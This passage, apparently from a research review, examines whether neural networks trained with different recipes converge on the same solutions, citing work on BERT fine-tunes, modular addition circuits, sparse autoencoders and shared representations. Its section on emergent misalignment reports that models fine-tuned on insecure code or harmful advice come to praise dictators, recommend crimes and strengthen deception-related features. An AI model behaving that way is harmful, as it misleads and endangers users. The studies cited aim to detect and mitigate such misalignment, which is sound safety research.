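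But a classifier can identify an ingredient from the weights with very few errors even when that ingredient explains almost none of the similarity between networks. For example, networks might have 10,000 weights, each varying at random with a standard deviation of 1. One optimiser adds a fixed pattern of +0.05 and −0.05 to the weights, and another adds the opposite pattern. The pattern accounts for only 0.25% of the variance. A classifier that has learned it can add up its effects over all 10,000 weights, which puts the two groups ten standard deviations apart, so it would make about three mistakes in ten million. Yet two networks with the same optimiser would have an expected cosine of just 0.0025, too small to notice in any single pair. Eilertsen and colleagues make the related point that two real networks with the same recipe may well be farther apart than two with different recipes.

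The weights of fine-tuned image networks carry a faint but readable trace of the classes in their training data. Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, introduced a test that uses networks fine-tuned on different selections of image classes. A classifier has to predict, from the weights of a single layer, whether a given class was in a network's training data. Heo, Seo and Yoo (2026), in *What Linear Probes Miss*, developed a method that gets 91% right for one architecture, ResNet, where guessing would get 50%. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Reference Matters*, raised this to 97%, mostly by subtracting the pretrained weights before looking for the classes. Without that subtraction, the weights mostly reflect the networks' shared pretrained ancestor. Plain distances between weights are enough to group such networks by ancestor, but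 finding the classes takes a trained classifier.

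## Same recipe, different solution

Networks whose training recipes differ only in the random seed can solve the same task in different ways. Two networks can also make nearly the same predictions even though their weight changes have almost nothing in common. Comparing weights therefore may not show which networks share a solution.

### One hundred fine-tunes of BERT

The best-known demonstration uses BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

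On the standard test, all 100 fine-tunes scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two of them gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions, and there were 526 questions out of 9,815 that all 100 got wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a test of sentence pairs on which common shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words, but "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On swaps like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, compared with 50% for guessing. On another type of sentence, it ranged from 4% to 76%.

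The fine-tunes did share some failures. None scored above 4% on passive sentences, such as "The senators were helped by the managers", which doesn't imply "The senators helped the managers". Most of the variation between them was in one of the test's six categories.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many minima that a network like BERT is equally likely to reach, and that the seed determines which one a run ends in. They also guessed that the fine-tunes would vary more if each had its own pretraining run. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) supports that guess with several BERT models pretrained from different seeds. On HANS questions where the shortcuts give the wrong answer, two fine-tunes with the same pretraining seed agreed 88.3% of the time, and two with different pretraining seeds agreed 81.9% of the time. Some of the agreement among McCoy's fine-tunes therefore came from their shared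 pretraining run.

A wide spread in accuracy doesn't prove that the fine-tunes use different strategies. HANS repeats a few sentence patterns many times, so a small shift in a model's tendency to answer "implies" could flip hundreds of answers. The weights of the same 100 models provide better evidence.

### Loss barriers between strategies

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) measured the loss along straight lines in weight space between McCoy's fine-tunes. They found large loss barriers between some pairs, whereas earlier work on image networks had found none between fine-tunes of one pretrained network.

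Their measure, the convexity gap, is the highest barrier on any stretch of the line. Suppose the loss at five points along a line is 1.0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.5 and 1.0. The loss never rises above its value at the ends, so the ordinary barrier is zero. But it rises by 0.4 between the two dips, so the convexity gap is 0.4.

Grouping the models by this measure gave one cluster of 88 and another of 12. Juneja and colleagues used only ordinary MNLI examples to find the clusters, but the two groups scored differently on HANS questions where the shared-words shortcut gives the wrong answer. The larger cluster averaged 30.1% on these questions and the smaller one 9.6%. Their MNLI scores were nearly the same, at 84.4% and 83.9%.

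The 12 models behave as though a sentence were an unordered bag of words. The other 88 are more sensitive to syntax, though their score of 30.1% is still worse than guessing. They tend to use a different shortcut, treating a sentence as if it implied every complete clause inside it. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" doesn't imply that the artist slept, but a model has to recognise the clause to make that mistake. The clusters therefore correspond to two flawed strategies.

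Juneja and colleagues checked several other explanations. Differences in neuron order could create barriers, but when they searched for the best reordering with the methods of *Git Re-Basin*, the best match kept the original order. Some models could also have needed more training. In a second set of 100 fine-tunes, trained to recognise questions with the same meaning, models near the edge of the weaker cluster drifted towards the stronger one as training continued, but those at its centre became more firmly settled in it. Curved paths of nearly constant loss still connected the two groups of MNLI models, so the barriers block only the straight route between them.

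The clusters also depend on the base model. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer. Its fine-tunes did better on HANS and formed no clear clusters, so someone who studied only RoBERTa might have concluded that the task leads every fine-tune to the same region.

For BERT, at least, a cluster in weight space corresponds to a solution. The shared base model can't explain the split, since all 100 fine-tunes started from it. Plain distance between the fine-tunes also separated the two strategies. But all 100 are presumably much closer to one another than to a separately pretrained BERT, because they share a starting point and fine-tuning took only three passes through the data. A researcher who compared them with unrelated models would see one tight cluster and miss the difference in strategy.

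*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) reports a similar link for image networks. Some of its experiments trained networks first on pictures with an added cue to the right answer, such as a box, and then on pictures without the cue. Networks with no barrier between them behaved identically on test pictures that changed the usual relation between cue and content.

### The Clock and the Pizza, step by step

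BERT is too large for anyone to read its whole algorithm from its weights. Networks that do modular addition are small enough that researchers can try, and the two best-known algorithms they have found are the Clock and the Pizza. Zhong and colleagues used addition modulo 59, but addition on a twelve-hour clock is an easier example to follow.

Both algorithms first place the numbers on a circle, 30 degrees apart. To add 10 and 3, the Clock adds their angles, 300 and 90 degrees. The sum is 390 degrees, which is the same angle as 30 degrees, so the answer is 1. A network stores each angle as a pair of coordinates. To compute the coordinates of the summed angle, it must multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which attention layers can do.

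The Pizza finds the midpoint between the two numbers instead. The midpoint of 10 and 3 is on the line through the circle's centre that points to 15 degrees one way and 195 the other. The midpoints of 11 and 2 and of 7 and 6, pairs that also add up to 1, are on the same line. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to identify the midpoint's line. The areas nearest to each line are two opposite slices, hence the name. Because the midpoint can be on either side of the centre, the network needs absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily.

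The network gives every candidate answer c a score and picks the highest. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the scores are:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 0.97 for 7 and 6 but only 0.26 for 10 and 3, so the correct answer to the second sum outscores the others by a smaller margin. For 10 and 4, which are opposite each other, the midpoint is the centre itself. Every line passes through it, and all the scores are zero.

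No two of the 59 numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, but nearly opposite pairs cause almost as much trouble. Pizza networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a Pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

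The extra factor also helps tell the algorithms apart, since only the Pizza's score for the right answer should depend on the difference between a and b. Zhong and colleagues measured this dependence on a scale from 0 (complete dependence) to 1 (no dependence). Their example of a Pizza network had a value of 0.17, and their Clock network had a value of 0.85.

Which algorithm a network learned depended mainly on a hyperparameter that Zhong and colleagues call the attention rate. At 0, the attention layer gives every input equal, fixed weight, and at 1, it uses the weights it has learned. Networks trained at low rates learned the Pizza and those trained at high rates learned the Clock, with a sharp change in between. Wider networks needed a higher rate to learn the Clock. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the balance between attention, which favours the Clock, and the linear layers, which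 favour the Pizza and gain more from extra width.

Many networks fitted neither description. Of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly, only about 34% arranged the numbers in clean circles. The share was between 6% and 12% for transformers with two to four layers. Because these experiments varied the recipe as well as the seed, they are stronger evidence that the solution depends on the recipe than that a single recipe can lead to several solutions.

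### Are they really different?

McCracken and colleagues count the Clock and the Pizza as two versions of one abstract procedure. In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make a more specific claim. They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released, grouped the neurons that use the same circle, and applied PCA to the inputs those neurons receive. In both networks, two components explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed the same filled disc.

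A little trigonometry explains the disc. To a good approximation, each neuron receives one wave that depends on a and another that depends on b:

cos(θ_a + φ) + cos(θ_b + φ′)

Here θ_a and θ_b are the positions of the two numbers on the circle, and φ and φ′ are shifts that the neuron has learned. If the two shifts are equal, the expression becomes

cos φ × (cos θ_a + cos θ_b) − sin φ × (sin θ_a + sin θ_b)

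The two brackets are twice the midpoint's coordinates. Neurons with equal shifts therefore receive only the midpoint from that circle, which is the Pizza's method. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found this pattern in the supposed Clock, and conclude that the true Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in training.

This is strong evidence that the two networks have more in common than Zhong and colleagues thought. Their output scores still differ, 0.17 against 0.85, since later layers can use the same midpoint in different ways. The recipe still matters at this level of description. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues gave a network the positions of a and b side by side instead of adding or mixing them first, the shifts were independent and the points formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which needed four components instead of two.

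### Composing permutations

Modular addition forms a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The ways of shuffling a pack of cards form another group, in which combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) used groups to test whether networks converge on the same solution.

"A Toy Model of Universality" proposed a single algorithm that networks could use for every finite group. The algorithm uses representations, which assign a matrix to each operation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined operation. The network multiplies the matrices for its two inputs and selects the answer whose matrix matches the product. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the algorithm is the one known as the Clock.

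Most groups have several representations, and different networks may use different ones. Chughtai and colleagues therefore checked whether networks of different architectures all used this algorithm, and whether they used it with the same representations. Their analysis of the weights and outputs indicated that the networks consistently learned the algorithm. But the particular circuits in each network, and the order in which they developed, were arbitrary. They called this mixed evidence for universality.

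In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander and colleagues disputed even the shared algorithm. As McCracken and colleagues describe it, Stander's team trained networks on permutations under identical conditions and found circuits based on cosets. A coset is a particular kind of subset of a group, such as all the shuffles of a deck that move the top card to third place. If the first shuffle moves the top card to third place, and the second moves the third card to fifth, the combined shuffle must move the top card to fifth place. Enough facts like this identify the combined shuffle without matrix multiplication.

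Since the training conditions were the same, this disagreement is probably about how to interpret the networks, not what training produced. McCracken and colleagues favor the coset account. They argue that it fits their own description of modular addition, in which neurons respond to "approximate cosets", sets of numbers that are near one another once the circle has been rearranged.

Counting a circuit's parts avoids some of this argument about what they do. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a network on two inputs and copied the activity of a few components from one run into the other. If the answer changes to match the run the activity came from, those components carry the relevant information. The circuit's size is the smallest number of components for which this works often enough.

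Thirty recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, each classified the number of ones so far as odd or even with 100% accuracy. With a required success rate of 90%, ten had circuits of two neurons, nineteen had circuits of three, and one had a circuit of four.

He and colleagues also examined five language models with the architecture of GPT-2 small that differed only in their seed. The models had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". At a required success rate of 95%, some models needed two attention heads and others three, but at a lower threshold all five needed two. One model's circuit went from two heads to three and back during the second half of its training. A set of heads that works 94% of the time is hardly a different solution from one that works 96% of the time, so the language models are weaker evidence of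 different solutions than the recurrent networks, whose circuits ranged from two to four neurons.

### Two dictionaries for one model

Researchers often use sparse autoencoders to look for common features in language models. These are separate networks that learn to express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a direction that ideally stands for one concept, and some researchers expected the dictionary to contain the features the model itself uses.

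In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activity with different seeds. For one layer of Llama 3 8B and a dictionary of 131,000 entries, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Features also differed across seeds in several layers of three language models. A popular design called TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input, depended more on the seed than an older design that penalises total feature activity.

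The two dictionaries had only 30% of their features in common, even though they described the same model. So if a researcher tested convergence by training one autoencoder on each of two models, a 30% overlap would not show that the models differ. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way of dividing up the model's activity rather than a complete list of its true parts.

In a more encouraging later study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an autoencoder trained with another seed. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the model's activity and predict text. The unstable ones had little effect individually, and most responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

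Unstable features can also be different descriptions of the same thing. Suppose one autoencoder has features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). The closest matches have a cosine of 0.8, so a test that required 0.9 would find no features in common. But both pairs span the same plane, so either can describe any point in it. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect in an artificial model whose true features they knew. The autoencoders recovered the right subspace but divided it differently with each seed. The 30% figure therefore underestimates how much structure the dictionaries share, although it is still evidence against treating each entry as a natural unit of the model.

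### Perpendicular updates, matching predictions

The clearest case of different weights with matching behaviour comes from adapters that predict brain activity. In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026) adapted Qwen3-Omni, a model that processes video, sound and text, to predict brain scans of four people watching *Friends* and several films. They repeated the training with 15 seeds and compared all 105 pairs of rank-16 adapters.

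The average cosine between two weight updates was 0.026, an angle of about 88.5 degrees, but the adapters' changes to the predictions had a correlation of 0.934. Ying and colleagues measured these changes from the frozen model, so the shared base model did not inflate the correlation. The largest singular values of the updates were 60 to 80% as large as those of the frozen matrices, so the updates weren't negligible.

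As with the Wikipedia adapters, the cosine is low mainly because each seed gives a different random A matrix. Perpendicular updates can still have the same effect if the inputs are redundant. Suppose a layer receives two numbers that are always equal in real data. One adapter adds the first number to the output and the other adds the second, so their weight changes are (1, 0) and (0, 1). These changes are perpendicular, but they give the same output for every real input and would differ only if the two numbers were unequal.

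Real inputs are only partly redundant, and the adapters' agreement built up gradually. The changes in a single module's output had an average cosine of 0.151. For the model's internal activity as a whole, it was 0.355 after one layer, 0.595 after sixteen, and 0.860 at layer 32, where the predictions are made. Ying and colleagues considered whether random differences between the layers were averaging out, but that would have raised the agreement to at least 0.82 by layer 8. It was only 0.43 to 0.54, so the cause of the slower rise is still unclear.

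The adapters had the same base model, data and hyperparameters, so their agreement is no evidence that a different recipe would produce the same predictions. It also doesn't guarantee that the adapters would agree on very different inputs. McCoy's fine-tunes also looked almost interchangeable until tests on HANS showed differences between them.

The table gives an example of each combination of weights and solution. "Same solution" means a shared strategy for BERT, matching predictions for the brain adapters, and equal circuit size for the recurrent networks.

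| Weights | Solution | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Same | Two BERT fine-tunes from the same cluster in the work of Juneja and colleagues, with little or no loss barrier between them and similar mistakes on HANS |
| Similar | Different | Two BERT fine-tunes from different clusters, which have the same ancestor and nearly equal MNLI scores but rely on different shortcuts |
| Dissimilar | Same | Two brain-encoding adapters from different seeds in the work of Ying and colleagues, with a cosine of about 0.026 between their updates and a correlation of about 0.934 between their effects on the predictions |
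| Dissimilar | Different | Two separately trained recurrent networks in the work of He and colleagues, both 100% accurate, one with a circuit of two neurons and the other with a circuit of four |

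## Convergence that was tested across different recipes

Some similarities between networks persist despite large changes to the training recipe. Most are in predictions or representations, and only a few are in weights. How broadly each finding applies depends on which parts of the recipe the researchers changed.

### One path through prediction space

Networks with different architectures do not share a weight space, but researchers can still compare their predictions. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) did this in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, using networks that sort the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10 into ten classes. For each picture, a network gives ten probabilities that add up to 1, so nine are free to vary. Its predictions for all the pictures therefore form a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions, and training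 moves that point along a path.

To measure how far apart two networks are, Mao and colleagues use the Bhattacharyya distance. For one picture it is

−log Σ √(p_c × q_c)

where p_c and q_c are the probabilities that the two networks give to class c, and the sum runs over the classes. Identical probabilities give a sum of 1 and a distance of 0. With only two classes, a network that gives (0.9, 0.1) is 0.11 away from one that gives (0.5, 0.5) and 0.51 away from one that gives (0.1, 0.9). The distance between two networks is the average over all the pictures.

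Some networks learn faster than others, so comparing them after the same number of training steps would exaggerate their differences. They are instead compared at equal progress. Progress runs from 0 at "ignorance", where every class has the same probability, to 1 at "truth", where the right class always has probability 1. A network's progress is the position, on the shortest curve between these two points, of the point closest to its predictions.

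Mao and colleagues trained 2,296 configurations and saved each about 70 times, which gave 151,407 snapshots. The configurations covered six kinds of network, from simple fully connected ones to vision transformers. They also varied the optimiser (three kinds), learning rate, batch size, seed (ten), whether training used weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and whether it used random alterations to the pictures. A relative of PCA that works from distances captured 76% of the "stress", its equivalent of explained variance, in three dimensions and 98% in fifty. In a smaller experiment on ImageNet, three dimensions captured 84%.

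Some of this resemblance is unavoidable, since every network starts out close to guessing and every successful one ends up close to predicting the correct labels. But the networks also deviate in similar ways from the shortest path between those two points, which the shared endpoints don't explain. This is probably because they learn the same easy images early and the same confusing ones late. Networks first trained on random labels started from a very different place but soon joined the same path.

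Snapshots from training runs can also produce dominant components simply because they behave like random walks. However, thousands of unrelated walks would each add their own directions, so the share of variance explained would fall as the collection grew. Mao and colleagues saw this in the weights when they applied PCA to one configuration trained from several random starts. The variance explained by the top few dimensions fell in proportion to the number of starts. Differences in the order of the neurons could account for some of that fall. Even so, networks can converge in their predictions without lying in a shared low-dimensional subspace of weight space.

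Architecture still affects the training path more than any other part of the recipe. Fully connected networks and vision transformers take a different path from convolutional networks. The optimiser and batch size have the next largest effect, while weight decay and altering the training images make little difference. A large residual network (a convolutional design with shortcuts between layers) follows almost the same path as a small one but moves along it faster.

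The paths differ more on images outside the training set. For these images, three dimensions capture 63% of the stress, and the median error ranges from 9.6% for large residual networks to 39.7% for fully connected ones. Networks that learn the training images in a similar order can therefore generalise very differently.

Every configuration had the same pictures, labels and objective, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the task from the effect of these particular data. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) examines linear models, which are simple enough to analyse exactly, and argues that the path has few dimensions because the task does, not because the networks are inflexible. In a talk with the same title as the original paper, Griniasty added that networks trained on different tasks also lie on a surface of few dimensions. If the task does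 determine the path, the networks share a common solution in the full sense, though in their predictions rather than their weights.

### Recurring directions in the weights of image networks

*On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (Guth and Ménard, 2024) provides evidence about the weights themselves. It studies networks based on VGG-11, a design with eight convolutional layers. Each of these layers combines information across neighbouring pixels and across channels, which are the outputs of the previous layer's neurons.

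PCA of the weights across neighbouring pixels gave nearly the same few patterns in every layer after the first, whether the filters covered 3×3, 5×5 or 7×7 pixels and whether the training data came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. The patterns appeared even when the labels were random, so they don't depend on correct labels. Guth and Ménard then froze these patterns and trained only the weights across channels, which could differ more between networks.

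Each channel weight refers to a neuron in the previous layer, so comparing these weights requires some form of alignment. Instead of matching neurons one by one, Guth and Ménard show both networks the same pictures and find the rotation A that brings the activity of a layer in one network, φ(x), as close as possible to the activity in the other, φ′(x). If a neuron in the next layer of the first network has weights w, its equivalent in the second network has weights Aw, because

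(Aw) · φ′(x) ≈ (Aw) · (Aφ(x)) = w · φ(x)

The last step holds because rotating two lists of numbers in the same way leaves their dot product unchanged. The next step after the rotation is to find the main directions along which a whole layer's weights vary and compare those directions between networks. Two layers can share these directions even if no neuron in one has an exact counterpart in the other.

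Searching for a rotation can itself create similarity, but this search fits the activity of one layer while the score compares the weights of the next, so the search does not maximise the score directly. A score of 0 is the similarity between a layer and a randomly rotated copy of itself, and 1 is the similarity expected of two layers whose neurons are random samples from the same distribution.

Networks trained on different sets of photographs, including two non-overlapping sets of 100 ImageNet classes, shared their main directions in the early and middle layers. The similarity decreased towards the final layers, which have to separate the particular classes in each dataset.

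A comparison with random labels makes the result more convincing. Networks trained on two different sets of random labels resembled each other through the fifth layer, but their similarity to networks trained on the true labels was only about 0.2. All the networks had the same architecture, pictures and optimiser, so these alone don't produce the directions that networks learn from true labels. The random-label networks did train four times as long, which could explain some of the difference.

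The finding covers networks of one design, trained with one optimiser on small photographs. These networks also shared frozen patterns that Guth and Ménard supplied. Kaushik and colleagues also looked for a shared subspace in networks they trained from scratch on different datasets, but all of those networks had one architecture, ResNet-50. Neither study shows that a transformer would learn corresponding directions.

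### A few universal neurons

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared individual neurons across five GPT-2 models that differed in their random seed. They recorded every neuron's activity over 100 million tokens of text and correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in another. Only 1 to 5% of neurons were universal, meaning they had counterparts in the other models that consistently responded to the same inputs.

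The universal neurons usually had a clear interpretation and fell into a few families. Some switch off attention heads. Others change how certain the model is about the next token, or raise or lower the probability of a whole set of tokens. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that they appear early in training and tend to stay universal, especially in the later layers. Setting their output to zero changed the models' predictions, while doing the same to all the other neurons changed them very little, which would make the universal neurons important far out of proportion to their number.

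Across five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed, at least 95% of neurons had no consistent match, so neuron-by-neuron convergence is the exception even within one recipe. The models could still share more than their matching neurons, just as sparse autoencoders with different features can share a subspace. The universal neurons that did match are limited evidence of a common solution, because varying only the seed rules out the seed as the cause of the similarity but not the data or the design of GPT-2.

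### The Platonic representation hypothesis, tested

The evidence for the Platonic representation hypothesis comes from the widest range of recipes. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with different architectures, objectives and training data. The models that did better on a standard set of visual tasks had more similar representations. They propose that this happens because each additional task rules out some representations, leaving fewer that work for a model that can do many tasks.

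They then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, their measure finds the ten nearest pictures according to the vision model and the ten captions nearest to its own caption according to the language model. The score is the fraction of picture–caption pairs that appear in both lists, so four shared pairs give a score of 0.4. With 1,024 pairs, the score expected by chance is 10/1,023, or about 0.01. Language models that were better at predicting text had higher scores with the vision models.

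A shared seed or base model cannot explain agreement between a model trained only on pictures and one trained only on text. But the training recipe still had some effect on agreement. CLIP models, which learn from pictures and captions together, agreed with language models more than other vision models did, and fine-tuning them to classify ImageNet pictures reduced the agreement.

The objective also matters in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2024), which compares 64 vision models on 23 datasets. Two models might represent flowers similarly but medical scans differently, so the study tests whether the pairs of models that are most alike on one dataset are also most alike on another. The average correlation between datasets was 0.76. It was highest for self-supervised models, which learn from pictures without labels, and lowest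 between models trained on labels and models trained on captions. Architecture and size had less influence.

Ciernik and colleagues also found many pairs of models that both did well on ImageNet but had dissimilar representations. But on datasets limited to one kind of object, such as flowers, pairs with similar accuracy tended to have similar representations. Whether strong models have similar representations therefore depends partly on the images used to compare them.

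The study's design does not fully support the claim in its title. Only models trained on captions used the largest datasets, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, used labels. Ciernik and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap could confound the effects of objective and data. Separating those effects would require training models with each objective on each dataset.

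Gröger and colleagues applied their calibration against shuffled data to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a global measure, compares all the similarities between inputs at once. Its correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while the correlation for nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

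The calibration may remove too much. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that it corrects the best score over all pairs of layers. The correction therefore depends on whichever layers score highest by chance, and these need not be the layers that really match. If s is the observed score and c is the threshold from shuffled data, the calibrated score is

(s − c) / (1 − c)

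Suppose a small model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.20, and a large one scores 0.55 with a threshold of 0.35. The raw score rises with size, but the calibrated score falls from 0.38 to 0.31. For the LLaMA-1 language models, Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared models at a fixed depth instead, the trend kept its sign after calibration. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

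*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), by Koepke and colleagues, reports that agreement on neighbours collapses on larger sets of inputs, and concludes that models share only a coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to the test becoming stricter as the set grows. The ten nearest of 1,000 pictures are the closest 1%, but the ten nearest of 100,000 are the closest 0.01%, and models can agree on the closest 1% while disagreeing on the closest 0.01%. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the number of inputs, agreement stayed nearly stable in their tests with certain text models and layers.

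*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that the calibrated measures differ both in scale and in what they compare, since some compare relations between inputs and others distances. Shi and colleagues report that the paper finds global agreement in minimum spanning trees, which are the shortest sets of links that connect all the inputs. But they calculate that about 88% of the links that two models share join an input to its nearest neighbour. The shared links are therefore mostly evidence of local agreement.

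*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise finds the link between ability and similarity only in the nearest-neighbour measure. The best-supported conclusion is that capable models group inputs far more similarly than chance would predict, even when one is trained on pictures and another on text. This is convergence, but it is narrower than a shared model of reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds a philosophical objection to the wider claim. A correlation between two models doesn't determine what either one represents, because several features of the world could produce the same correlation.

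All these studies also used models that other people had already trained. The models differ widely in architecture, data, objective and size, but these factors vary together. Some of the agreement could also come from overlaps in what people choose to photograph and write about.

### One direction for emergent misalignment?

One claim of convergence that matters for AI safety is about language models that turn harmful. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. Other researchers later produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports.

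In 2025 Anna Soligo and colleagues tested whether models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets become misaligned in the same way. They averaged a model's internal activity over its misaligned answers and subtracted the average over its aligned answers, which gave a direction in activity space. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the directions from different datasets had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Removing the direction found in one fine-tuned model also reduced misalignment in others. If every misaligned model had this direction, a single detector might work for all of them.

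But *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) notes that the models all came from one family, Qwen2.5. The fine-tunes could have inherited the direction from their base model instead of each arriving at it independently.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) offers evidence of inheritance from the base model. Nadaf gave an untouched Qwen2.5-14B model the same answers twice, once with an instruction that the speaker was reckless and once that the speaker was cautious, and recorded the difference in its activity. In four subjects, including medicine and code, these differences lay in similar subspaces. Removing the shared subspace from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no such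 effect. The structure that carried the misalignment was therefore in the model before the harmful fine-tuning began. It might also exist in other base models, but we can't tell from fine-tunes of this one.

The similarity extends to individual components. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on medical, financial and sports advice, and ranked 368 attention heads by how strongly each pushed the model's activity in the misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. If the rankings were random and independent, the expected number would be about 0.001. Replacing each model's top five heads with those of the base model lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% for the finance model, and by smaller amounts for the other two. These tests used only nine prompts. The heads also had the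 same starting weights in every model, so comparing the overlap with random rankings makes it look more surprising than it is.

Changing the data can reduce the similarity between directions even when the base model stays the same. Li and colleagues suspected that the original datasets gave similar directions partly because they all consisted of people asking for advice. They rewrote the medical advice as computer code without changing its content, and in Qwen, the cosine between the directions from the two versions was only 0.46. In another model, Olmo, medical and financial advice gave a cosine of 0.77, but medical advice and insecure code gave −0.04.

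Removing a direction had equally mixed effects. Removing the medical fine-tune's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised the rate to 15.3%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also finds that misalignment is sensitive to superficial features of the data, such as answer length, and reports only limited evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment.

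Olmo fine-tunes on similar kinds of advice also had similar directions, which extends part of the original finding to another base model. This does not show that Olmo and Qwen have the same direction, because their activations have different coordinates, and comparing directions between them requires a translation from one to the other.

Syed attempted such a translation with small models from four families: Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral. All four were fine-tuned on the same insecure code with nearly the same recipe. Syed measured how often the models put code into answers to 115 questions unrelated to programming. Subtracting a model's own direction reduced the number of such answers by 21 to 51, and random directions did much less in three of the four families. Directions translated from another family reduced the number by 13 to 46 in six of the twelve pairings. But random or perpendicular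 directions of the same size worked about as well, so the experiment did not show that the translated directions had an effect of their own.

This is weak evidence against a shared direction, because the translation was linear and relied on only 115 prompts, and unwanted code is a narrow measure of misalignment. A looser form of agreement has more support. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders on four openly available models and found that misaligned fine-tuning strengthened features related to deception, manipulation, sarcasm and attempts to bypass safety training. Misalignment may therefore involve similar concepts in different models, perhaps because the models learned them from similar text.

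The table lists the ingredients that each study varied and those that could still account for its result.

| Study | What was similar | Ingredients varied | Fixed or not separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | Path in prediction space | Architecture, optimiser, hyperparameters, seed | Dataset, labels, objective |
| Guth and Ménard | Main directions of weights in early and middle layers | Photographs, classes, seed | Architecture, optimiser, frozen patterns |
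| Gurnee and colleagues | 1–5% of neurons | Seed | Architecture, data, objective |
| Huh and colleagues; Gröger and colleagues | Nearest neighbours among inputs | Architecture, data, objective, pictures or text | Ingredients vary together |
| Ciernik and colleagues | Which pairs of models are most alike | Architecture, size, data, objective | Objective and data overlap |
| Soligo and colleagues | Misalignment direction | Fine-tuning data, adapter settings | Base model family |
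| Haseeb and Tahir | Three of the top five attention heads | Fine-tuning data | Base model, LoRA settings |
| Li and colleagues | Misalignment direction, for similar data formats only | Content and format of fine-tuning data | Base model within each comparison |
| Syed | No specific direction shown to transfer | Base model | Fine-tuning data, nearly all training settings |
| Vetter and colleagues | Descriptions of strengthened features | Base model | Possible overlap in pretraining text |

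## Controls that separate recipe from solution

For almost every finding of convergence, some shared ingredient of the training recipe could still explain the similarity. Researchers who train their own networks, rather than only collecting finished ones, can decide in advance which ingredients to vary. To do so, they write down the claim and the recipes it covers, list everything the networks will have in common, and vary whatever on that list could make the networks similar without a common solution.

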